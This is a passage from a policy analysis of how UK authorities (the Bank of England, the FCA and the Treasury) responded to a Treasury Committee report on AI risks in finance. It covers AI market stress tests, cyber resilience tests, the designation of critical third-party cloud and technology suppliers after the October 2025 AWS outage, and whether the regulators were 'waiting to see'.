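The committee wanted AI-specific tests "to build firms' readiness for AI-driven market shocks", as Breeden quoted it in her reply. Taken literally, the committee was asking for a test of markets. It had also complained about the lack of AI-specific cyber tests, so it is fair to judge the regulators on both. But an excellent cyber test would not make up for a missing market test.

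The Bank had already considered the idea. Breeden discussed AI-related stress tests in a speech in October 2024, and the FPC called stress tests a useful tool for understanding AI in April 2025, nine months before the committee reported. Jonathan Hall of the FPC thought an AI scenario could be "valuable". He told the Treasury Committee that the question for the FPC was whether AI was changing the shocks firms might face, and that the Bank's tests might start to include AI scenarios for that reason.

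Hall's account of the 2008 crisis is probably the best argument for a test across many firms. Banks had packaged mortgages from different parts of the United States, assuming they would not all go bad together. Suppose two borrowers each have a 5% chance of defaulting. If their defaults are unconnected, the chance that both default is 0.25%. If they always default together, it is 5%, or 20 times as high, although neither borrower is any riskier. Hall said that the link between mortgages went from very weak to very strong when people across the country got into the same trouble. The institutions that lost a lot had not realised how much they depended on that link staying weak.

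Trading models could cause the same kind of trouble. A firm could test its own model for years and learn exactly how often the model sells heavily, without finding out whether its competitors' models would sell in the same hour.

### A market scenario from shock to result

The Bank has not published a design for an AI market test, but it could adapt the system-wide exercise. The following hypothetical example shows how that might work for gilts, the bonds the British government sells to borrow money.

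The stress test begins with a hypothetical shock in which a large AI company fails to repay a bond on a Monday morning, technology shares fall 15% in two days, and gilts fall 3%. The Bank sends 60 firms the same prices and made-up news stories, and asks what they would buy and sell over the following week.

That might be enough in an ordinary exercise, but in this one each firm would also have to list the AI models that influence those decisions, including models that only advise a human trader. For each model, the firm would give the supplier, the version, the instructions, the amount of money affected, the limits on what the model can do, and the person who can switch it off. The firm would also run the model on the scenario and report both what happened and what managers had expected.

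The Bank then adds up the firms' answers. In this example, every £1bn of net sales lowers gilt prices by 0.2%, on top of the scenario's original 3% fall. The Bank tells the firms about the extra fall and asks them to revise their plans for the week.

| Round | Extra fall that firms know about | Planned sales | Planned purchases | Net sales | Extra fall that results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | £12bn | £7bn | £5bn | 1.0% |
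| 2 | 1.0% | £15bn | £5bn | £10bn | 2.0% |
| 3 | 2.0% | £16bn | £5bn | £11bn | 2.2% |

Each row shows a new total for the whole week, so the Bank doesn't add the rows together. The firms' plans hardly change between the last two rounds, and the extra fall settles at a little over 2%. Most of the damage in round two comes from firms that sell more, but £2bn of it comes from buyers who cut their purchases. A test that covered only selling would miss that £2bn.

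To find out how much of this was due to AI, the Bank could ask the same firms to repeat the exercise with their models switched off. If net sales then came to £6bn, the extra fall would be 1.2% instead of 2.2%, so AI would account for slightly under half of the 2.2%. Without this comparison, the Bank might blame AI for selling that would have happened anyway.

A 2.2% fall might be unpleasant but manageable. Net sales of £25bn in the third round and £60bn in the fourth would be much more worrying, because nothing obvious would stop prices falling further. The Bank should also worry if users of one supplier's model accounted for £10bn of the £16bn of sales, because one faulty update could then make the outcome a lot worse. No firm would fail, but the Bank might press some firms to change their limits, or prepare to lend against gilts or buy them itself in an emergency.

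### Why firms may not know the answers

Firms may not know how their models would behave in conditions missing from the training data. A gradient boosting model, for example, splits its inputs at thresholds learned from past data. If the largest daily fall in that data was 4%, the model has no threshold above 4%, so it treats a 10% fall exactly like a 4% one. The firm can still run the model on the scenario and report a precise result, but that result is based on much milder days.

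A language model can give different answers to the same question. If a firm runs its trading agent through the scenario 100 times and the agent never sells everything, the true chance of it doing so could still be as high as about 3%. That risk may be tolerable for one firm, but it is more worrying if 200 firms use similar agents, particularly if the same conditions would lead them all to sell.

The scenario also has to include the inputs that the models respond to. A traditional stress test gives firms paths for variables such as growth, inflation and house prices, but a model that trades on headlines and minute-by-minute orders can't use a GDP forecast. The Bank would have to invent the headlines and orders. If it left this to the firms, their results might differ because they had imagined different crises.

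Results would also go out of date when a model changed, so a firm might have to retest its agent after accepting an update from its supplier. Mutton told the Treasury Committee that knowing when a model had changed was crucial and very difficult. He thought it would help to have better records of how developers train and update their models. He thought techniques for explaining what the models do would help too, but might not be enough by themselves.

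In one respect, though, AI should be easier to test than people. A fund manager can only guess what she would do in a panic, and may well overestimate how calm she would be. Her firm can run its model through a simulated panic thousands of times, changing one detail each time. If a firm with billions of pounds at stake can't or won't do this, the Bank has still learned something important about its controls.

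### What the Bank offered in April

Breeden agreed in the Bank's reply that stress tests were valuable, but she did not promise a dedicated AI test. She said the Bank was analysing how AI could affect the economy and the main financial markets, and was trying to include AI scenarios in its cyber and operational tests. It was also simulating markets in which AI agents trade, to see when the agents herd.

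The scenario analysis is meant to ensure that the Bank's other tests cover a wide enough range of outcomes. For instance, one scenario might have AI raising productivity so slowly that investors in AI lose their money, and another might have it spreading so quickly that established companies fail. This is a sensible way to choose what to test, but it doesn't require firms to do anything, so a pension fund that has never asked whether its bond manager uses AI still wouldn't know.

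The simulations have a similar limitation because they use the researchers' agents, not the ones that firms have bought or built, so they are a poor substitute for asking firms directly. But they let the Bank change one thing at a time. For example, it could raise the share of traders using the same model from 20% to 80% and find out roughly at what point problems start, which no exercise with real firms could do. So it seems reasonable to run simulations first and use them to decide what to ask firms.

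In May 2025, the Bank and the FCA had also set up an AI Consortium, where people from industry and elsewhere discuss AI with the regulators. One subject is how AI could make trouble spread faster between markets. These discussions could help the Bank design a market test, but they can't show how firms' plans would interact.

### The AI in the current system-wide exercise

The system-wide exercise now under way covers private markets, where investors lend to companies or buy them without going through public exchanges. The Bank announced its plan for the exercise in December 2025, according to The Standard's *Bank of England sees greater financial risks from AI and lending*. That was the month before the committee's report, so the exercise can't be a response to it.

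In June 2026 the Bank published a severe scenario, apparently for this exercise, in which trade fractures, inflation soars and UK GDP slumps (Lyon, 2026, *Bank of England reveals Armageddon-style scenario for stress test*). The Bank wants to know whether companies could still get credit if such a downturn hit private markets and the losses spread to asset managers, other investors and banks.

AI is a secondary part of the scenario. Claims Journal reports that AI companies lose value in it and that AI development is held back. For example, a pension fund with £1bn in a private credit fund that had lent a quarter of its money to data centres would lose £100m if those loans fell 40% in value. The exercise should help show whether such investors would then stop lending to other businesses.

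That does test one AI risk, that of investing in AI, but not what happens when AI advises investors or trades for them. It also does little to test private credit funds' fear that AI would ruin the software companies they had lent to, because AI development stalls in the scenario. Slower progress might even help those companies, though a deep recession would hurt them.

In October, Claims Journal carried a Bloomberg report in which an anonymous source said that turmoil caused by AI was among the options for the next system-wide exercise. Another source said the Bank had made no decision, and a third said there were options besides AI. The report is decent evidence that officials were discussing the idea, but not that they were likely to choose it.

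Even if they do, the results will probably not be available before 2028, assuming the next exercise starts after the current one ends and takes about as long. The current exercise will finish in 2027, more than a year after the Bank announced it.

The best reason to wait before running an AI stress test is that there may not be much to test yet, since few firms plan to let AI agents execute trades. A big exercise takes up a lot of time at the firms involved, and it could show only that humans still make most of the decisions.

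But the number of firms is not the right measure, because a few large firms could matter more than a hundred small ones, and the count leaves out people who follow a model's advice. The FPC expects the risk to grow, and a test that takes more than a year needs to start before the danger is obvious. The Bank could begin with a much smaller exercise, such as asking the 20 largest gilt traders to run their models through one bad week. This would show whether firms can answer the questions at all, which seems worth knowing before designing a full test.

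Hall offered a different reason for not treating AI separately. He told the Treasury Committee that the big question was whether AI brought "something that is really new" or developed existing risks. If it mostly makes existing risks worse, it belongs in the tests that already cover them, and a separate AI test might miss how it interacts with ordinary problems like debt. This is a good argument for including AI in existing tests, as the Bank has done for cyber-attacks, but it doesn't justify leaving AI traders out of the market tests altogether.

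### The 2027 operational test

The Bank has moved further on cyber-attacks. In its November *Financial Stability Report*, it announced that the 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test would include a scenario involving frontier AI. According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the test will assess how individual firms and the wider sector respond to incidents and restore services, and how the disruption could affect financial stability.

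The test could be useful even if the attack in it looks familiar. A payment system failure affects customers the same way whether an AI or a person found the flaw. AI is more likely to change the number and speed of attacks. A bank that can rebuild one system in a day may be unable to rebuild five at once, and it can't borrow engineers from another bank that has the same problem. A scenario with a single attack on a single firm would therefore miss most of what frontier AI changes.

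Business Quarter reports that the authorities scheduled an exercise for December 2026 on how they would coordinate if several incidents involving frontier AI happened together. If two banks and a payments company all went offline on the same morning, someone would have to decide whether to extend the payment system's hours, whether the incidents were connected and what to tell the public. It would be better to settle who that is beforehand. The exercise tests officials, so it won't show whether the banks themselves could cope.

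The Bank is also updating CBEST to reflect what attackers can now do. Otherwise, a firm could get a reassuring result against testers who work at human speed and then face criminals who work faster. In July the Bank set up a forum in which firms with access to advanced models share what they learn with the regulators, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre. Those firms are presumably among the best prepared, so their experience may be a better guide to the attacks than to how well an average firm would handle them.

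Some of the preparation began before the committee reported. Breeden pointed out that the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which brings together authorities and firms, had published two scenarios in which attackers use new AI technologies. Firms could use these in their own tests. In October 2026 the group ran an industry-wide simulation of disruption at a global cloud provider, a year after the outage at Amazon Web Services.

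Firms have good reason to take part seriously. Business Quarter reports that 88% of respondents to a survey by the Bank and the FCA expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years. The regulators are also consulting until 26 February 2027 on cyber risk management guidance that explains existing requirements and adds no new rules.

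Together, these steps should meet the cyber part of what the committee wanted, if the 2027 test goes ahead with a demanding enough scenario. The committee set no deadline, so the Bank isn't late. The MPs were only part of the reason the Bank acted, because it was already working on AI scenarios by April and would have had to act anyway after new models appeared in the spring.

The announced exercises cover several simultaneous cyber incidents, but the Bank has not said that any of them will combine an attack with a market crash, the kind of coincidence the FPC feared in November. A bank with enough capital for the crash and a good recovery plan for the outage might still get into trouble if the outage prevents it from collecting the cash it needs that afternoon.

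### The FCA's answer

The FCA's reply is in the Treasury Committee's *7th Special Report* (2026). Regulation Tomorrow's summary of the reply does not mention an AI stress test of any kind. The closest it comes is the FCA's statement that AI's effect on cyber resilience needs a "system-wide response" and that the FCA was exploring new ways to contribute.

It makes sense for the Bank to lead, since it has run these exercises before. The Bank of England's list of FPC members includes the FCA's chief executive, so the FCA has a say in what the Bank looks for. But a market test would need the FCA's active help, because it supervises many asset managers and trading firms that the PRA does not. The FCA's AI Live Testing programme is no substitute, because it tries out a few firms' systems in fairly ordinary conditions. That would not reveal that 50 funds' trading models would all sell gilts on the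 same afternoon.

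## Who oversees the technology companies that banks depend on?

On Monday 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in northern Virginia kept some British customers out of their bank accounts. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, rents out computers, storage and software over the internet. *UK govt pressed on safeguards for financial firms after Amazon server outage* (Gerace, 2025) reported that afternoon that the failure had disrupted more than 1,000 companies worldwide, including Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland. All three banks belong to Lloyds Banking Group, so a Lloyds customer who kept a Halifax account as a backup could have lost access to both. The London Stock Exchange Group's data services and the website of HMRC, the UK tax authority, were also affected, according to Financial Institutions News.

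No UK financial regulator had direct authority over AWS that day. The Treasury had been able to give them that authority since January.

### How one fault reached so many firms

According to Amazon, the outage started in the system that other computers use to find one of its databases. Computers look up each other's numerical addresses by name, much as a phone looks up a number in its contacts. One of the automated programs that AWS uses to update these addresses ran late and replaced a new set with an old one. Another program then deleted the old set because it was out of date, which left the database with no address. The database still worked, but other computers couldn't find it. Other AWS services that relied on it then failed, and AWS took about 15 hours to restore everything.

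A British bank can depend on computers in Virginia without storing any customer data there. Suppose its app runs on computers in London but checks every login with a service in Virginia. If that service fails, customers can't log in, even though their money and records are safe in London. The bank might not have a contract with AWS, because it could have bought the login software from a small company that does.

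It can still make sense for banks to share a supplier. Suppose ten banks run their own data centres, and each is offline for two days a year. If they all move to one cloud provider that is offline for only half a day a year, each bank's customers lose service for a quarter as long. But all ten banks now go offline at the same time. Before, when one bank went offline, the other nine usually kept working, and a shopper could pay with another bank's card.

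Every bank in this example made a good decision for its own customers, but together those decisions made the financial system easier to disrupt. No single bank has much reason to fix this, because it would pay the full cost of a second supplier while its competitors would share the benefit of a more stable system.

### How concentrated are the suppliers?

AI makes firms more dependent on outside companies because few firms build their own large models. The Bank and the FCA's October 2026 survey found third-party AI in 53% of high-materiality systems, the ones that matter most to the business (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). The 2024 survey's figures on the same subjects count different things.

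| Subject | 2024 survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| AI from outside suppliers | 33% of all AI use cases | 53% of high-materiality AI systems |
| Share of the three largest cloud suppliers | 73% of the cloud suppliers that firms named | 79% of cloud and computing relationships |
| Firms' understanding | 34% claimed complete understanding of the AI they used | 24% claimed deep understanding of third-party AI systems |

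The increase from 33% to 53% may not be real, because firms may already have been buying in more than half of their most important systems in 2024. The figures for understanding come from different questions, one about all of a firm's AI and the other about the AI it buys. If the 24% is a share of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, it represents only about 25 firms.

The cloud figures are the most alike, but different firms answered each time, so a change of six percentage points could easily be noise. The figures also count relationships without weighting them by spending or importance, so a bank that runs its payments on AWS counts the same as a broker that stores old files there. Hillier, the committee's chair, told the Treasury's witnesses that three companies provided 73% of cloud services in the UK. Her number matches the one in the 2024 survey, but the survey covers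 the suppliers of the financial firms that replied, not the whole UK cloud market.

The Treasury itself has estimated that two-thirds of UK firms rely on the same few cloud companies, a figure that The Next Web's *The UK just declared Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle ‘critical’* (2026) repeated when the first designations came. The estimate appears to date from 2020, so it is weak evidence about the market now, but it suggests that the Treasury had known about the problem for a long time.

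The supply of AI models was less concentrated than the supply of cloud services in 2024, when the top three accounted for 44% of the model suppliers that firms named. But many of these models run on the big clouds, so a bank that buys from two competing AI companies may still depend on one cloud provider for both.

### The power to designate

UK regulators used to oversee technology suppliers mainly through the financial firms that used them. The FCA could tell a bank to manage its cloud provider better, but the bank then had to persuade a much larger American company to cooperate. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 created the critical third parties regime to deal with this, by adding sections to the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000.

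The legal test is in *Part XVIII Recognised investment exchanges, clearing houses, CSDs and other parties* of the older Act. The Treasury may designate a supplier only if it thinks that a failure or disruption "could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system". It must consider how much the supplier's services matter to activities essential to the economy or to financial stability, and how many and what kinds of financial firms use the supplier.

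Size alone is therefore not enough. A company that does the payroll for 500 small brokers could fail and inconvenience many people without threatening the financial system. A much smaller company that connects six large banks to the payment system would be a stronger candidate for oversight. The word "confidence" widens the test, because an outage that costs nobody any money might still frighten people into moving their savings.

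The Treasury makes the decision. It must first consult the FCA, the PRA and the Bank, give the supplier written notice, and consider any written objections. HM Treasury (2024) sets out its approach, and Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties* explains the usual order. A regulator recommends a supplier, and the Treasury writes to that supplier if it sees merit in the recommendation. The letter begins a three-month stage of a process that takes about six months in total.

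The regulators published their rules for designated suppliers on 12 November 2024, and the regime took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the timeline in the FCA's *Critical third parties*. But the rules bind a supplier only once the Treasury has designated it, and for the next 18 months they applied to no company.

### What a designated supplier must do

A designated supplier must follow six fundamental rules, which Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares with the broad principles that apply to financial firms. These rules require it to act with integrity, skill and prudence, to manage its risks, to keep its affairs under control and to be open with the regulators. More specific rules on operational resilience cover areas such as governance and the risks in a supplier's own supply chain, according to Morrison Foerster's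 *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*.

The supply chain rules matter because suppliers depend on other companies. A payments company with excellent software might still stop working if its cloud provider fails. The regulators also expect a designated supplier to test itself against severe scenarios and to assess its own compliance every year.

During a serious incident, the supplier must keep the regulators and its financial customers informed. A bank whose app has stopped working needs to know quickly whether the fault is its own. If it isn't, the bank's engineers can stop searching their code and switch to the backup plan, and the bank can give customers an honest estimate of the delay.

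The regulators can demand information, assess a supplier's resilience, make rules for it and enforce them. Lucy Rigby, then the minister for financial services, told the Treasury Committee that they could also impose conditions on a supplier's services and censure it publicly. The Act also allows them to stop a supplier from serving financial firms. That threat isn't very credible against a large cloud provider, because carrying it out would cause the disruption that the regime is meant to prevent. The regulators still have some leverage, because a ban on new contracts would be easier to use and a public reprimand could reduce a company's sales.

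The regulators' remit is narrow. According to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), designation is not the same as authorisation, and oversight covers only the resilience of the services a supplier provides to UK financial firms. The regulators have no power over Amazon's retail business, or over whether it charges banks fair prices.

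### The questions in autumn 2025

During the outage, Hillier wrote to Rigby to ask why the Treasury had not designated AWS. Her letter, quoted in Vixio's *MPs Press UK Treasury On Delays To Critical Third Parties Regime*, listed Lloyds Banking Group among the firms that the failure seemed to have disrupted. The next day in the House of Lords, Lord Harris of Haringey, who chairs the National Preparedness Commission, asked the government for its assessment of the outage (Hansard, 2025).

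Rigby appeared before the committee on 4 November. "We have not yet designated any company," she told Dame Harriett Baldwin, a Conservative. Baldwin asked whether the Treasury was assessing any companies. Rigby said that naming them would be commercially sensitive, and her official James Fairburn would not say whether the regulators had recommended any. When Baldwin asked whether there would be a designated company in a year's time, Rigby said she suspected there would.

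Bobby Dean, a Liberal Democrat, pointed out that the companies weren't resisting designation. AWS had told the committee in October that it expected to be designated, and so had Google Cloud. "You cannot be happy with that," he said. Rigby replied that the UK already monitored operational incidents well, and that the authorities had activated their usual response to the AWS outage. This fairly described what happens after a failure, but the new regime was meant to address weaknesses beforehand.

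Dean was also worried that HMRC held taxpayers' data overseas, since a fault in Virginia had affected its services. HMRC may hold data overseas, but the outage is weak evidence of that, because a website can rely on a foreign service for something as small as a login check. Hillier asked whether anyone in the Treasury could at least find out where financial firms' data was. Rigby said she would be "very, very surprised" if nobody could, and promised to confirm it in writing.

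The hearing also included a dispute over whether the Treasury could start a designation itself. Baldwin asked Fairburn whether only a regulator could do so, and he said, "That is right." Later in the session Hillier told him that nothing in the Act stopped the Treasury from starting one, and Fairburn said, "We should check." Gerace (2025), in *UK finance ministry puzzles lawmakers over workings of critical third parties law*, reported that the officials and the minister had been accused of misstating their own legislation.

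Hillier was right, because the Act obliges the Treasury to consult the regulators but not to wait for them to recommend a supplier. The Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)* now states that the Treasury may designate suppliers without a recommendation. The Treasury therefore could not blame the regulators for the delay, though it had good reason to want their advice. Fairburn said that supervisors were best placed to judge which services were critical, and a designation that ignored them would have been easier for a supplier to challenge.

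After the committee's report in January 2026, Rigby said that the Treasury was still gathering evidence about several possible designations and that she expected to make the first decisions "this year". Hillier objected that the powers were "sitting unused while we remain vulnerable", according to Computer Weekly.

The European Union's equivalent law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, also began to apply in January 2025. EU regulators named 19 critical technology suppliers that November, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). The UK made its first designations eight months later. The two regimes differ, and the UK wants a shorter list, but a shorter list doesn't seem to explain the delay.

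### The nine designated suppliers

The Treasury announced its first four designations on 10 July 2026, and they took effect three days later. Rachel Blake, the minister in charge by then, had questioned witnesses in the inquiry as a member of the committee. She wrote to her former colleagues on the day of the announcement that more designations would follow, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026).

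The Treasury designated five more firms as critical third parties on 17 November. The legal names in the table come from the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* for the first four firms, and from Wraight (2026), *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, for the rest.

| Supplier | What it mainly provides to financial firms | Announced |
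|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL | Cloud computing | July 2026 |
| Google Cloud EMEA Limited | Cloud computing | July 2026 |
| Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited | Cloud computing and software | July 2026 |
| Oracle Corporation UK Limited | Cloud computing and databases | July 2026 |
| BlackRock Financial Management, Inc. | Aladdin, a platform for managing investments | November 2026 |
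| Bloomberg L.P. | Market data and trading tools | November 2026 |
| Bottomline Technologies Limited | Payments software | November 2026 |
| Broadridge Financial Solutions Limited | Trade processing and investor communications | November 2026 |
| Form3 UK Limited | Payments technology | November 2026 |

The second group is more varied, and the Treasury evidently looked beyond the biggest names. Few bank customers will have heard of Form3 or Bottomline, but a failure at a company that handles payments for several banks could stop wages from arriving.

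BlackRock's place on the list is also relevant to the committee's worry about herding, because many investors use its Aladdin system to measure their risks. The regime covers failures such as Aladdin going offline during a market fall, when investors might not know what they held or how much they could lose. But resilience rules would do little if Aladdin worked perfectly and led 50 funds to sell the same bonds, because its service would not have been disrupted.

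The Treasury expects the total to stay small, although the law sets no limit. It says it consulted the suppliers to keep the decisions proportionate. The companies' public reactions were polite. Bloomberg's European director, Constantin Cotzias, asked for "a coherent global approach", which is reasonable for a company that may have to answer similar questions in several countries. The UK regulators have signed an agreement with their EU counterparts to share information and coordinate oversight.

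### Has the Treasury designated anyone for AI?

The committee wanted the Treasury to designate the "major AI and cloud providers" by the end of 2026. The Treasury designated most of the major cloud providers more than five months early, but it has not finished designating the AI providers. None of the nine companies on its list mainly develops AI models, and the list does not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

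Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to AI models through their clouds, so a good deal of AI could come under oversight indirectly. But the July announcement describes the four companies as providers of cloud services and technology, and does not mention AI. When Hillier brought up the concentration of cloud suppliers in November 2025, Rigby answered that "cloud is not the same as AI". Hillier said there was a big area of overlap. Both were right, and how much AI the designations cover depends on the size of that overlap.

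Suppose a bank uses a language model through Google Cloud to check payments for signs of fraud. If the data centre fails and the model goes offline, the problem looks like an ordinary cloud outage, and the regime could well apply. But if the developer updates the model and it starts to miss one kind of fraud, nobody gets an alert, because every system is still running. The rules on managing changes might help if the regulators count the model as part of a critical service, but the regime is built around disruption and is not well suited to a service that keeps running while giving wrong results.

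If the bank buys the model directly from an AI company, the regulators may not oversee that company at all. If the AI company rents its computers from AWS, the regulators could ask AWS about the computers, but they would have no equivalent right to ask the AI company how it tests updates.

The Treasury has a decent legal reason for not designating AI developers so far. It can designate a company only if it believes that a failure could threaten the financial system. Being important or having risky technology isn't enough. Most firms still keep AI agents away from payments and trading, so if a popular chatbot stopped working for an afternoon, it would mainly disrupt office tasks such as writing emails. The 53% figure doesn't show that AI developers meet the legal test, because a system can be very important to one insurer without being important to the economy.

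The Treasury could still add AI developers later. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) describes the July designations as part of a rolling programme, with more expected as the regime develops and the risks to the sector change. This is less demanding than what the committee asked for, because a rolling programme has no deadline.

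It is hard to know when to act. A plausible trigger would be several large banks relying on the same AI model to approve payments and being unable to manage without it for a day. If the Treasury started only then, it would need another six months to finish, and AI use can change a lot in that time. It could shorten the delay by gathering evidence now on the AI companies most likely to meet the test, even if none of them meets it yet.

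### What oversight leaves unchanged

Designation does not directly reduce banks' dependence on a few large suppliers such as AWS. It might slightly increase that dependence if banks' purchasing teams treat the regulators' attention as a sign of quality and choose designated suppliers over smaller rivals. The regulators' statement that designation is not authorisation should discourage this, but cautious purchasing teams may not find the distinction very convincing.

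A British supplier would not solve the problem by itself. Dean asked Rigby whether the UK should have its own AI capability for finance, and she said the country was developing some but could not be independent. If all the banks moved to one British cloud, a single fault could still stop all of them. The UK would gain more control over the supplier, and perhaps some protection from foreign politics, but it would not have more suppliers to fall back on. The trade body techUK argues that sovereignty rests on control and choice; of these, choice matters more for outages.

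Financial firms remain responsible for managing their suppliers, as the Treasury and the regulators stress. A bank can keep a simpler backup system, or run the same service on several clouds at once, as Form3 does with its payments platform. If one cloud fails, the others keep running. Using several clouds costs more, because the bank pays for spare capacity and has to avoid convenient features that only one cloud offers. The extra cost can be worthwhile for payments, but almost certainly isn't for a tool that summarises meetings.

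A small bank has less choice. It can't make Amazon redesign anything, and it can't see how many other banks depend on the same service. The regulators can ask Amazon on behalf of everyone, which is probably the most useful part of the regime. For example, they could find out which UK services rely on Virginia and press AWS to provide an alternative for those services. HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* says the regulators will also review from time to time whether each supplier still meets the test and whether their own oversight works.

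They probably would not have prevented the outage of October 2025. It was caused by an unusual coincidence of timing between automated programs. Amazon's own engineers had not foreseen this, and a regulator reviewing documents is unlikely to have spotted it. Better knowledge of who depended on what could still have kept more banks working that day, and earlier warnings could have helped the rest.

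In November the three regulators began consulting on how to recover the cost of this oversight, with a deadline of 19 January 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). If the work cost £9m a year, an equal split among nine suppliers would be £1m each, which would be negligible for Amazon but might matter to Form3. A split by revenue would charge small suppliers less, but if a small payments company needed the most supervision, the cloud companies would pay for more than the work they cause. Either way, suppliers may pass some of the cost on to banks, and banks to their customers.

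## Were the regulators waiting to see?

The committee said that the authorities were taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. It pointed to the Treasury's unused power over technology suppliers, the regulators' reliance on monitoring, and a remark by Tom Mutton of the Bank of England that supervision had "to be about dealing with the impact of situations when they occur". All three authorities rejected the "wait-and-see" description in replies that the committee published on 16 April 2026.

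The committee and the regulators disagreed partly about what "wait and see" means. The phrase describes most of what the regulators did before the report if it means studying a risk and putting off binding action until there is more evidence of harm. If it means doing nothing, the charge is plainly wrong, because the Bank of England and the FCA had studied AI in finance for years.

### The committee's evidence

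Mutton's remark is weaker support than it looks when quoted alone. Hillier had asked whether the regulators would notice a rogue piece of data in a model. According to the Treasury Committee's transcript, Mutton first answered that the approach "has to be about frameworks and accountability", and then said that it "also" had to deal with the effects of failures. A regulator that plans for failures isn't necessarily waiting for one.

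Jonathan Hall of the FPC gave the committee stronger evidence of waiting to see at the same hearing. He described AI's risks to the whole financial system as "hypothetical future worlds", said "Our job at the moment is to monitor" whether they were growing, and said the FPC would respond if they did. That is almost literally waiting to see. But Hall also said the firms themselves were the first line of defence, followed by the regulators that supervise them, so the FPC is not meant to act first.

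The regulators did do some work in advance. David Geale told the committee that when large firms discuss AI uses they are considering, the FCA tries to make sure they have controls in place before they go ahead. Mutton said the Bank was watching for AI moving into more critical markets without a matching increase in firms' understanding and safeguards. That is a specific warning sign, though he didn't say how much of an increase would be enough.

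The committee's best evidence of a wait-and-see approach was the unused power to designate suppliers. But that evidence counts mainly against the Treasury, because the Bank and the FCA had already written their rules and could not designate suppliers themselves.

Lucy Rigby agreed that the regulators would monitor AI and step in if something went wrong, which also fits the charge of waiting to see. In the same answer, according to the Treasury Committee's November transcript, she said some in the industry wanted more specific guidance on particular uses of AI, but she thought the framework as a whole was right. When John Glen asked whether the Treasury, the FCA and the PRA disagreed about any of this, she said no, but added that some friction in future might not be unhealthy.

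### What each authority said in April

The Treasury replied that it supported safe adoption, not adoption at any cost, and disputed that the regulatory framework was ineffective, Financial Institutions News reports. It also said that existing rules already require firms to manage the risks of their technology, including AI. But the committee's complaint was that the authorities were "not doing enough to manage the risks" (Jones, 2026, *Financial services exposed to ‘serious harm’ from AI risks*), not that firms could do what they like with AI. The Treasury's reply doesn't fully address that complaint, because a rule can exist without anybody checking how it works in practice.

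The FCA made a similar argument about its own rules on conduct, governance and consumer protection, and pointed to its supervision and testing programmes. It also said AI was changing things so fundamentally that the regulator had "steered away from traditional methods of rules and guidance", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks*.

These two arguments are hard to reconcile. If the existing rules already cover AI, the FCA should be able to explain how they apply to a credit model. If the technology is too new for that, the FCA is waiting to see how it develops, at least on that question. In the same reply, the FCA agreed to share examples of good practice, which suggests it was comfortable with that kind of guidance.

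The FCA's testing schemes were stronger evidence that it was not waiting for something to go wrong, because they let firms test products before customers depended on them. By October 2025, more than 132 firms had applied to its Supercharged Sandbox and about 50 to AI Live Testing, and Jessica Rusu said she had doubled the number of firms that could take part. However, the FCA accepts only about 30% of applicants to its innovation services, and no firm has to apply.

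The Bank's reply, a seven-page letter from Sarah Breeden dated 1 April, was the most detailed. Breeden wrote that the Bank had "invested heavily in analysing the current and future risks" and "will not hesitate to act when justified". Both statements are consistent with waiting to see, because a regulator that analyses a risk and promises to act once action is justified is still waiting, perhaps for good reasons.

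### Sorting the Bank's list

Breeden backed up her reply with a long list of work. It began with a 2022 discussion paper from the Bank and the FCA, which set out how their rules applied to AI and asked whether the rules needed to change. The list then covered the 2023 model risk principles, the FPC's framework for monitoring AI, and the AI Consortium, in which regulators and industry discuss the technology.

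The consortium has been working on four subjects: dependence on a few suppliers, the spread of AI into areas such as credit and trading, the explainability of generative AI, and the risk that AI will make trouble spread faster between markets. Breeden said the consortium would publish a report in 2026. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June show that the group kept meeting after the committee's inquiry ended.

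A taskforce of authorities and firms had also produced material that firms could use directly. In May 2025 it collected existing guidance on managing the risks of AI. It later published a model for dividing security work between financial firms and their AI suppliers. Without a clear division, a bank might, for example, expect its supplier to watch for stolen passwords while the supplier expects the bank to do it.

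The PRA met twice in October 2025 with chief risk officers from some of the largest firms. It shared its views on topics such as independent validation and overfitting, which is when a model learns accidental patterns in old data that won't recur. It also made AI a supervisory priority for 2026, so its supervisors would ask firms about it.

Much of the rest was international. The Financial Stability Board made sound practices for AI a priority in 2026, the PRA co-chairs AI work at the international body for insurance supervisors, and the Bank works with the G7 on AI and cybersecurity. Breeden also included the Bank's own use of AI to forecast economic growth and take notes, which may help its staff understand the technology but doesn't protect savers.

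The table sorts the main items on her list, together with some of what the FCA and the Treasury have done.

| Kind of work | Before the committee's report | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 2022 discussion paper, AI surveys, FPC framework, AI Consortium, roundtables with firms | Fourth AI survey, further work on AI agents in payments and markets |
| Advice and expectations | 2023 model risk principles, FCA's 2024 AI Update, taskforce's guidance and cyber scenarios | FCA's examples of good and poor practice |
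| Binding action | Rules for critical third parties, which did not yet apply to any company | Nine designated suppliers |

Nothing in the middle column placed a new duty on a financial firm because it used AI. The model risk principles come closest. They are expectations rather than rules, but a bank that ignored them could expect trouble from its supervisor. Supervisors do much of their work in private, so the public record may leave out cases in which they made a bank change a model. However, Geale knew of no such cases at the FCA in October 2025.

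### When is it reasonable to wait?

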